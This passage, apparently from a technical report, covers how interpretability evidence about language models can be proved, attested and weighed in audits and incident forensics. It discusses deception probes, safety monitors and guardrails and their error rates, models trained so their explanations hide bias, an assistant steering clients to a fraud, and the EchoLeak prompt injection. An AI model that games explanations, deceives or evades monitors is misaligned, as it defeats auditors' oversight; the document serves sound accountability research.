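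Much of the conflict arises because the two studies varied and compared different things. Mahale changed the analyst's settings and included circuits that barely work. The Pythia study changed the inputs, and in the four larger models every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale compared statements about location and size, while the Pythia study tested whether one circuit could replace another. A statement about location can easily change while the computation stays the same.

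Other work fits this reading. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds that circuits in Gemma-2-2B share 58% to 77% of their connections when the example texts change, while the steering vectors built from them stay nearly the same and have similar effects on behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 97% between repeated runs on an image classifier. This does not contradict Mahale's results, because only the random seed changed between runs, and the seed made almost no difference in his study either. Better methods may help with some choices. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method that gives more consistent circuits when the data change, though it also finds that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits.

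For the painkiller case, the provider should avoid basing its argument on a claim such as "the age check is in layers 18 to 22". A claim about the effect of changing the layer 20 activation, tested on many conversations, is less likely to depend on the analyst's settings. If the provider does present a circuit, the Pythia researchers recommend extracting it at least three times, keeping the connections that appear in most of the extractions, and testing it on other kinds of input. They also recommend keeping only the selected connections during the test. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, which raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points when the researchers tested the connections common to all their conditions.

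### Fixing the claim and the analysis in advance

The provider can choose among 360 analyses by combining three kinds of ablation, two patching directions, four output measures, five layers and three sets of source conversations. If 5% of them favour its claim by chance, it can pick from 18 favourable results. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about experiments on AI agents, where choices of prompt, model, sampling settings and measure multiply and often have no obvious default.

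The provider can fix this by writing down the claim, the analysis and the standard for success before running the tests. For example, it could commit to this claim: "If we replace the layer 20 vector at the last token of the user's message with the vector from a matching adult conversation, the lead of 'Ask' over 'Take' will fall by at least 1.0 in at least 18 of 20 cases." It could then publish a hash of the plan.

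Fixing the plan for a study in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to hide. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of Gemma's internal geometry, Mahale fixed the hypotheses, the analysis and the smallest effect worth reporting before anyone looked at the measurements. He also wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome, and kept a dated log of every departure from the plan. The result was the opposite of what he had predicted, and he reported it that way.

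After an incident, though, the provider could run all 360 analyses in private and then present the one that worked as its original plan. The auditor can limit this by choosing the 20 adult conversations after the provider has committed to a plan.

When a choice has no single right answer, the provider should report the spread of results across the reasonable options. Social scientists call this a multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes four steps: list the decisions that could have gone differently, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard combinations that make no sense, and run the rest. For the painkiller claim, the provider might report that the effect exceeded 1.0 in 31 of 36 combinations and that all five failures used mean ablation. This is more useful than an average because the auditor can ask why mean ablation differs.

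Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file if at least 80% of the specifications support it, or 90% or 95% under stricter rules. In his study, even the vaguest statement reached only 73%. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but the percentage depends on which specifications are listed, and a poor output measure counts as much as a good one. The provider should therefore justify the list and report how many specifications gave no result. Agreement across specifications also doesn't rule out an error they all share, such as a wrong label on a probe.

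Finally, the provider should list the rival explanations that its tests did not exclude. With invented results, the list for the painkiller case might look like this:

| Rival explanation | Test | Result | Excluded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends everyone who asks about pills to a parent | 20 adults who don't mention school | 1 told to ask a parent | yes, for conversations like these |
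| A hidden instruction produced the advice | replay without the instruction | still "Ask" | no; it may be a second sufficient cause |
| The model reacts to the word "homework" | 20 teachers who mention homework | 13 told to ask a parent | no |
| The layer 20 vector only relays an estimate made earlier | patches at layers 1 to 19 | not run | no |

The provider could conclude from these results that the assistant doesn't give this advice to everyone, but not that the model had detected a child, because the assistant also told most of the teachers to ask a parent.

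## Proving that the analysis was run as stated

An auditor has to trust the entries in that table. The provider says it ran 20 teachers' conversations through the committed model and that 13 got the advice, but the provider could have used a different model or changed a number. An analysis is a computation, so the provider can prove or attest it in the same ways as the original reply.

Take the "child user" probe that gave 0.93. Suppose it is a linear probe with weights *u*, and the provider published a commitment *D* to those weights before the incident. The statement to prove is then

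$$\text{there exist } W, u \text{ such that } W \text{ opens } C,\ u \text{ opens } D,\ \text{and } s\big(u \cdot h_{20}(W, x)\big) = 0.93,$$

where *h*<sub>20</sub>(*W*, *x*) is the layer 20 vector at the last token of the user's message and *s* turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the proof is valid, the provider can't have altered the score, computed it on another model or switched to a more convenient probe after the complaint. The weights and the activations stay private, which matters to a provider that would never hand them to an auditor.

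The proof still doesn't show that the label "child user" is correct. The auditor has to ask what a score of 0.93 stands for, just as they had to ask about an activation of 7.3.

### ExpProof

Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe what they believe is the first system for proving an explanation in zero knowledge. In their example, a bank refuses a loan and must explain why to the applicant. The bank would rather give a reason that nobody can contest than one that reveals discrimination. Because the model is secret, the bank could explain a different model, or adjust the explanation method until the result looks harmless.

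The explanation method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which approximates a model *f* near one input *x* by a simple linear formula:

1. Draw *n* random points *z<sub>i</sub>* around *x*.
2. Run the model on each point.
3. Give each point a weight π<sub>*i*</sub> = exp(−‖*x* − *z<sub>i</sub>*‖²/σ²), so that closer points count more.
4. Find the coefficients *w* that minimise

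$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \big(f(z_i) - w \cdot z_i\big)^2 + \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

5. Report the *K* largest coefficients.

The last term in the formula adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes unimportant ones to zero. If income gets a coefficient of +0.4 and existing debts get −0.7, the applicant learns that their debts mattered most and counted against them.

The bank commits to its weights in advance, and the method's settings are either public or also committed. Neither side can choose the random points, because they come from a hash whose key combines a number the bank committed to with one the customer sends. The proof covers the model's prediction at every point and uses a lookup table for the exponential function.

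The proof handles step 4 without redoing the minimisation, because the bank supplies both its coefficients and a second set of numbers that gives a lower bound on the lowest achievable value. If the bank's coefficients give a value of 0.52 and the bound is 0.51, no other coefficients can improve on them by more than 0.01.

Yadav and colleagues tried four versions of LIME, with uniform or Gaussian sampling and with or without distance weights. They also built BorderLIME for inputs so far from the model's decision boundary that every nearby point gets the same prediction. It searches outwards from *x* in several random directions until the prediction changes, then applies LIME at the closest point where this happened. The table's figures are for Gaussian sampling without distance weights.

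| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.25 KB |

These models are tiny. The networks have two layers of 16 units, the forests have five or six trees, and the data have 14 to 23 input features. Each explanation used 300 sampled points, so the proof has to cover 301 predictions. At Solberg's 92.5 seconds for one pass of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens, 301 predictions would take nearly eight hours.

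To measure fidelity, Yadav and colleagues drew 1,000 points near each of 50 test inputs and counted how often the linear formula and the model gave the same answer. The error bars for the four standard versions overlap heavily. On average, BorderLIME did at least as well as standard LIME, and raising the number of sampled points from 300 to 5,000 improved fidelity throughout. The proof a customer receives contains no fidelity score for their own explanation, although the bank could presumably prove one in the same way.

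### How a correct explanation can mislead

A high fidelity score wouldn't settle the matter either, as the exclusive-or network shows. Suppose we read any output above 0.5 as "yes" and apply LIME at (1, 0), shifting each input by at most 0.2. The inputs then add up to between 0.6 and 1.4, so the output is always at least 0.6 and every sampled point gets a "yes". The best linear fit is a constant "yes", with a coefficient of zero for both inputs. It matches the network at all of these points, so its fidelity is 100%. Yet flipping either input (1 to 0, or 0 to 1) changes the answer to "no".

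BorderLIME finds a place where the answer flips, but there are two such places, equally far from (1, 0). The answer becomes "no" when the inputs add up to 0.5 or less, and when they add up to 1.5 or more. Both coefficients are positive near the first boundary and negative near the second. The random directions determine which explanation the customer gets. Each explanation is accurate close to its own boundary and would come with a valid proof, but neither shows that the network computes exclusive-or.

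A dishonest bank can also build the deception into the model by training it with a penalty for explanations that look bad, so that the model's predictions are biased but LIME's explanations of them look innocuous. The proof is still valid because the committed model does produce those explanations. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and say that preventing it requires a proof of training. They see verifiability as one of several requirements for explanations, along with faithfulness, stability and robustness to attack.

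### Proved scores and signed verdicts

No published system yet seems to prove that probe scores, or the features of a sparse autoencoder (a small network that splits an activation vector into many rarely active parts), were computed correctly. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves a kind of attribution, but one that divides credit among suppliers of training data, such as hospitals, rather than among the words of a prompt.

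The closest match is *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which proves that the scores of reward models were computed correctly. Reward models are language models that rate a reply with a single number. They compute this number from the hidden state at the last token, so the final step is much like a probe. For models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, producing a proof takes 50 to 206 seconds and checking it takes 2 to 5 seconds. A linear probe adds only one multiplication per entry of the hidden state to a forward pass, so proving its score should be feasible at this scale.

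The proof by Liao and colleagues covers a version of the reward model that agrees with the original on which of two replies is better in 93.5% to 99% of pairs, so some rankings change. It starts from the vectors that enter the first layer, so someone else has to vouch for the step from text to vectors. Liao and colleagues say they don't prove that the reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

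Trusted hardware can certify an analysis more cheaply. In the system by Duddu and He, where a second language model checks each answer for confidential material, the hardware signs the result as

$$\sigma_{\text{mon}} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(h(M_{\text{mon}},\ \sigma_{\text{inf}},\ \text{verdict})\big).$$

*M*<sub>mon</sub> is the monitoring model, and σ<sub>inf</sub> is the earlier attestation that ties the answer to its model and inputs. Including σ<sub>inf</sub> stops the provider from attaching a clean verdict on one answer to another, and including *M*<sub>mon</sub> stops it from switching to a more lenient monitor. A probe score could be signed the same way if the probe ran inside the protected hardware.

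To interpret a verdict, the auditor still needs to know how the monitor works. If the software can't parse the monitor's answer, it records a leak, so a signed "leak" may only mean that the monitor failed to give a readable answer. "No leak" covers only the items that another program had marked as sensitive beforehand. The monitor's reliability also varies with the task. These are its results on answers from one model, gemma-2-9b:

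| Task | False alarms | Missed leaks | Share of alarms that were right | Share of leaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a private document | 0 | 2 | 100% | 98% |
| Finding what private sets have in common | 2 | 13 | 98% | 87% |
| Searching a private database | 9 | 2 | 68% | 90% |

The signatures are equally valid for all three tasks. Leaks were rarer in the database task, which partly explains the 68%. Going by the counts, about a tenth of the answers there contained a leak, compared with about half in the other two.

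Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attest that a safety filter ran before an AI agent's reply was sent. Their checks caught every simulated case of altered filter code, altered replies and altered attestations. But only 59% of the cases that one filter, Llama Guard 3, called unsafe were actually unsafe, and it missed 46% of all unsafe cases. It also ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered the program that called the filter but not the filter's own computation. The method requires an open-source filter, which lets a dishonest developer practise getting around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety.

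### RECAP

Some tools describe an activation in words. In a natural-language autoencoder, one model (the verbalizer) turns the activation into text, and another (the reconstructor) turns the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, users tend to treat the text as faithful. The provider could prove that both steps were run correctly and present the sentence "the user is a child worried about homework" with a certified reconstruction score.

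*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests whether such a score is good evidence for the individual claims in a text. Dingeto took a released autoencoder for layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B, which scores 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and changed claims in its texts to false ones, one at a time. This noticeably lowered the score for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive, but a good score is clearly weak evidence for any single claim. In small synthetic experiments, the two models also developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. When Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor, the score mostly stopped depending on that wording.

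His remedy, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the model being explained. During training, small linear classifiers read a chosen layer and predict chosen facts about the text. Their error is added to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}.$$

This pushes the model to keep those facts readable at that layer. Dingeto then trains new probes to check this, because the model and the original classifiers might have adapted to each other.

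On the small language model Pythia-160M, the facts were whether certain words had occurred in the recent text. With 64 such words, new probes reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. RECAP raised prediction error by 0.010 nats, or about 1% less probability for the correct next token, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats.

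A probe can then check the verbalizer's claims. On the RECAP model, it flagged false claims with 93% recall and 87% precision. It still separated true from false (AUC 0.95) when an adversary edited true words into false ones while keeping the reconstruction score high. In the same test, the same kind of probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

RECAP gave no advantage for words outside the chosen set. Even with RECAP, only 44% to 46% of the words the verbalizer stated were true, up from 6% without it. Most of the results come from a single training run each. The readability fades within a few hundred steps of further training unless the classifiers stay in place.

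RECAP shows what an activation stores but not whether the model uses it, which matters more for a causal claim. Patching the trained layer barely changed the model's behaviour. RECAP also can't help with the painkiller reply, because it has to be part of training and the weights behind that reply are already fixed. A provider with reliable labels could train its next model to keep "the user is under 16" readable, but that model might still send everyone who mentions homework to a parent.

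### What a proved flag is worth

Consider an illustrative probe for deception, with a valid proof for every score. It flags 90% of the runs in which the model is deceptive and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Suppose 1% of all runs are deceptive. Out of 10,000 runs:

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

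The chance that a flagged run is deceptive is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 198} \approx 31\%.$$

The proof makes it certain that the committed probe gave this score on this run, but the probability of deception is still 31%. Proving the score again, or with a better proof system, doesn't change that probability.

Other evidence can raise the probability that a flagged run is deceptive. If the auditor looks only at runs that drew complaints, and 10% of those are deceptive, the probability rises to 83%. If a second probe with the same error rates also flagged the run, the original 31% would rise to about 95%, but only if the two probes' errors were unrelated. That is unlikely if they were trained on the same examples.

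### What has to come with the proof

The 31% depends on the error rates, so a proved analysis is of little use without them. They should be reported with the number of cases used to estimate them. If the 2% came from 2 false flags in 100 honest runs, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 7%. The chance that a flagged run is deceptive could then be from 11% to 79%.

The auditor also needs the validation data, or at least a description of how someone decided which cases were deceptive. If the examples came from a model that had been told to lie, the probe may detect that instruction and miss deception that arises in other ways. When the data are confidential, hardware attestation can help. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests properties of large models and datasets with less than 11% overhead for common operations. A similar design could certify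 that the provider measured the error rates on a particular dataset with the committed model. It would not show whether the labels were correct or how many other analyses the provider had tried.

Finally, the provider has to show that the error rates apply to this run. They should come from tests on the same weights, because Dingeto found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The auditor can check this by comparing the weight commitment in the validation report with the one in the execution proof. The validation cases should also resemble the run. A "child user" probe might wrongly flag 2% of adults overall but 12 out of 20 teachers who mention homework, and the second figure is the relevant one for the painkiller conversation.

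## Judging the evidence after an incident

After a real loss, several parties usually hold parts of the record and some of it has already gone, whereas in the painkiller case one provider held all the evidence and the auditor could ask for more. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a hypothetical case. A regulated financial advice firm uses an assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant has a system prompt, a searchable store of documents, the customers' past conversations and a tool that can carry out transactions. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document, an instruction hidden in the input, a model update or a weak check on the transaction tool.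 The model may also have worked as built and given bad advice without any attack.

Suppose one client of this firm lost money on a bond, the Harbour Note, which the assistant had recommended. The client's lawyer claims that the network "knew" the note was fraudulent. Nobody makes this claim in the original case, and the findings below are invented. A court has already ruled that the note was a fraud, so the dispute is about whether the network knew. By Harding's standard, the lawyer must show that the network had an internal state that carried information about fraud, that the network used in making the recommendation, and that could have been wrong.

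### The evidence in order

| Evidence | Finding | Strongest sentence it supports | Rival explanation still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution proof | Valid, for weights committed in January | The committed weights turn this input into this reply. | A hidden instruction told the assistant to sell the note. |
| Run record | The input held a sales brochure and a regulator's notice that the issuer had no licence. It held no instruction to sell. | The notice was in the input when the assistant recommended the note. | The notice had no effect on the reply. |
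| Seed | The network gave "Harbour" a 90% chance, and the recorded draw picks it. | The network's own scores favoured the note. | Training taught the model to favour this note whatever the input said. |
| Activations | A replay returns the layer 30 vector just before the name. | The vector had these values, to within rounding. | The vector reflects something else, such as the high return on offer. |
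| Interventions | Vectors from 20 matching conversations without the notice raise the score of "Harbour" in 18 cases. | The state at layer 30 counted against the note, but not by enough to stop the recommendation. | The state reflects any official warning. |
| Validated probe | A "fraud" probe, fixed before the incident, gives 0.91. In tests it flagged 17 of 20 frauds and 8 of 20 honest firms without a licence. | The state resembled those the model has in conversations about frauds. | The probe responds to the missing licence. |

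The proof, the run record and the seed concern what went into the network and what came out. They are still worth checking first, because any of them could have ended the inquiry. For example, if the firm's system prompt had said "recommend the Harbour Note to every client", that instruction would have explained the reply without any analysis of layer 30.

If only two products were in contention, "Harbour" led the other by 2.2 points, which corresponds to its 90% chance. In the interventions, substituting the vectors raises that lead to 3.7 on average, or a chance of about 98%. The state that the lawyer calls knowledge therefore made the recommendation less likely. Something else made it more likely, and the investigator should look for it. Running the same input without the brochure would test whether the brochure was responsible, and running it on the model from before its last round of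 training would test whether that training was.

The interventions also support the probe's reading less directly than the table suggests, because the patch replaced the whole vector and the probe reads only one direction in it. The patch may have worked by changing something else in the vector, so the investigator should repeat it and change only the component along the probe's direction.

If that test succeeds, we can fairly conclude that the network had a state that usually accompanies frauds and missing licences, and that this state lowered the note's score. The error rates matter more here than the 0.91. The probe also flagged 8 of the 20 honest firms, so the evidence doesn't show that the network "knew it was fraudulent".

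Ezell and colleagues leave a similar question open about EchoLeak, an attack in which a hidden instruction made Microsoft's assistant reveal private data. On the public evidence, the assistant may have failed to tell the attacker's commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified the attacker's commands and complied anyway. They call both "cognitive errors", but define the term by observable behaviour and say it does not imply a human-like mental state. The distinction still affects the fix, because an assistant that misses signs of fraud needs better detection, while one that detects them but still recommends the product needs a change in how it makes recommendations.

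### Three investigators

The table describes the case where an investigator has access to everything. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators should organise the whole investigation around their level of access, because it determines what they can collect, preserve, analyse and report. In the case they discuss, the model provider has the weights and training data (white-box access), the firm has its deployment records (grey-box), and an outside regulator has only inputs and outputs (black-box).

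| Investigator | Strongest sentence about the Harbour Note | Verdict on "knew" |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, with the weights and the firm's run record | The network's state at layer 30 counted against the note and resembled its state in fraud cases. | Partly supported, but too strong |
| Firm, with deployment logs only | The notice was in the input, and the assistant recommended the note anyway. | Open |
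| Regulator, with inputs and outputs only | The assistant recommended the note to these clients on these dates. | Untestable |

The provider needs both the weights and the firm's record of the notice and the brochure to reach its verdict. Without that record, it would replay the wrong input and get the wrong activations.

The firm can resend the logged input to the provider's service, with and without the notice. If the reply changes, the notice has an effect, at least on the version now running. The firm still can't tell whether the model responded to signs of fraud or to the official tone of the notice.

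The regulator sees the client's question and the assistant's answer, but not the documents that the software added in between. The regulator could train a surrogate, a model that imitates the assistant's answers. A surrogate can reproduce the pattern of bad advice, but its activations are not evidence about the activations in the original network.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the findings in the original case by confidence. They give high confidence to the provider's finding, which traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. They give medium confidence to the firm's findings that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. They give low confidence to the regulator's finding, partly because the provider has since updated the model.

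Grading evidence by access is a useful first approximation, but each claim should get its own grade. If the regulator has signed transcripts, it can be very confident that the assistant recommended the note. The provider's "high" grade is harder to defend, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that tracing behaviour to training data is often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. The provider also has a stake in the result, since a finding of poisoned data may shift the blame to whoever supplied the data. An outside expert should therefore repeat the analysis on the committed weights.

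Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify a missing tool they call model-version attestation. It would tie an observed reply, with a verifiable time, to the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving conditions behind it. An attested pass with a committed run record would provide most of this. The regulator could then at least establish that the provider had shown it the model that produced the reply.

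### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the evidence that will vanish soonest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this order of volatility to AI systems:

| | Evidence | When an investigator can still get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPU memory, with activations and cached state | Usually only if somebody set up recording before the incident |
| 2 | Assembled context, the full text given to the model | If the serving software logged it |
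| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | If a capture was running |
| 4 | The server's main memory | In principle, though tools for reading AI software's data are poor |
| 5 | Serving logs | If logging was on |
| 6 | The document store | Yes, but its contents change |
| 7 | The agent's saved actions and memory | If the software keeps them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | If the party holding them cooperates |
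| 9 | Training data and its history | Usually only through the original developer |

A GPU reuses its memory for later layers and other users' requests, so it may overwrite an activation while the model is still writing the reply. Cached state lasts longer because the model uses it to generate later tokens, but the server frees that space too. Storage costs discourage providers from saving copies of either. The assembled context is small enough to keep, but the software builds it for one request and may discard it afterwards.

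Losing the context harms interpretability more than losing the activations, because a replay can recompute the activations but can't restore the context.

The parts of the context may be preserved separately and still mislead. Suppose the firm froze its document store two weeks after the assistant made its recommendation, and the frozen copy contains the regulator's notice. The firm might have added the notice a week after the recommendation. In that case, the network never received the document used as evidence that it "knew".

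Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the durable evidence is often the best guide to the cause of an incident, but the party harmed first seldom has access to it. The regulator should therefore ask the provider at once to preserve the weights, and only then start its own tests.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after the sale, and let the organisations that use the system monitor its operation.

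Article 12 doesn't mention activations, cached state, seeds or the assembled context. It sets minimum logging requirements only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The aai-institute guide to record-keeping notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A log of prompts, documents, replies and times would probably satisfy the article even if it contained no activations.

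These duties don't apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, delayed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The firm in the case files a serious incident report, but somebody would first have to establish that an investment assistant counts as high-risk.

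Even where the Act applies, the logs may not last long enough. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, gives six months as the minimum time that organisations using a high-risk system must keep them. A client may discover that a bond is fraudulent only when it stops paying interest, perhaps a year after buying it.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping much more than Article 12 specifies. Their list includes the inputs and outputs of every component and the model's written reasoning, exact version, temperature and seeds. They suggest keeping records longer for uses where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as help with financial decisions. They don't ask developers to store activations, but for serious incidents they propose secure access to the same model version in the same runtime environment, which would allow a replay.

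### What investigators can analyse and replay

Keeping the evidence doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret it in a way a court would accept. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogue the traces that an AI system leaves, from its planning through to its use. For each trace and each question an investigator might ask, they judge whether established forensic techniques are enough.

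Staeves and colleagues conclude that established techniques can show what an AI system did, such as which tools it called. Linking those actions to a user's input requires new techniques, even though investigators can obtain the relevant records. Methods for explaining a model's output need valid input data, and their results have unquantified uncertainty. Nobody has evaluated these methods for their forensic value, so Staeves and colleagues would start with documents, audits and version histories, and examine the model itself only as a last resort.

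This conflicts with Dehghantanha and Homayoun's high confidence in internal evidence. For claims that use the word "knew", the caution in *FALC* seems better founded. A probe's measured error rates help estimate some of the missing uncertainty, but they don't cover the analyst's choices, which can change the conclusion in circuit studies. Starting with documents may also save work. The lawyer might find an email showing that the firm had received the notice and left the note on its approved list, and that email could matter more to the client's claim than anything found at layer 30.

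*FALC*'s catalogue covers written reasoning and logs, but not activations. Staeves and colleagues tested it on one investigation, of a crash involving an Uber test car. Most of the 30 traces they classified were company policies and documentation. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the catalogue would work in a dispute about a language model's internal state.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, published in September, describes software that seals the record of an agent's run and can replay it in four modes:

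| Mode | What runs again | Could an analyst read the original model's activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The same weights, software and data | Yes, with a tool for reading them |
| Mocked | The surrounding application, with stored replies in place of the model | No |
| Semantic | The application, possibly with a different model | Only if the weights happen to be the same |
| Forensic | Nothing; the investigator reads the recorded timeline | No |

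The provider could use the exact mode, which won't start if the recorded files or the software image are missing. Even when it runs, its output is certain to match the original only if the original run was deterministic. The firm can't use this mode because it doesn't have the weights. It can run the other modes, but a semantic replay on a newer model would show only what the newer model does.

The mocked mode needs care in a case about unauthorised transactions because it substitutes the model's replies but not the responses of outside tools, so a replay can contact live systems. NovaFabric replaces tools above a permitted level of risk with harmless stubs unless someone overrides this. In the developer's own tests, none of the ten scenarios called a live model, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion.

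The sealed record contained every expected model call, but its completeness averaged 65% against the kinds of evidence each scenario should have produced. It does not cover the model's internal reasoning. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that later checks would not detect this.

### Common errors and how to recognise them

| Error | Sign |
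|---|---|
| Treating a valid proof as an explanation | The conclusion says "knew" or "recognised", but the only evidence is the proof. |
| Using a later state in place of the original | The copy of the prompt or document store is newer than the reply. |
| Assuming the model used whatever its activations contained | There is a probe score but no intervention. |
| Trusting a probe's label | The validation cases include no honest firms without a licence. |
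| Treating a gap in the log as proof that nothing happened | Nobody has said what the logging software could miss. |
| Presenting a stand-in as the original model | The test results don't identify the weights. |
| Giving the whole report one level of confidence | "The assistant recommended the note" and "the network knew" have the same grade. |

Asking the assistant is probably the most tempting error. If the lawyer types "Did you know the Harbour Note was a fraud?", the assistant may well answer "Yes, and I apologise". That answer comes from a new run, on an input that already calls the note a fraud. An admission timestamped after the recommendation is a sign of this error. Reasoning the assistant wrote before recommending the note is better evidence, because it was part of the original run. But Ezell and colleagues caution that such text does not always reflect how the model reached its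 answer, so it needs testing too.
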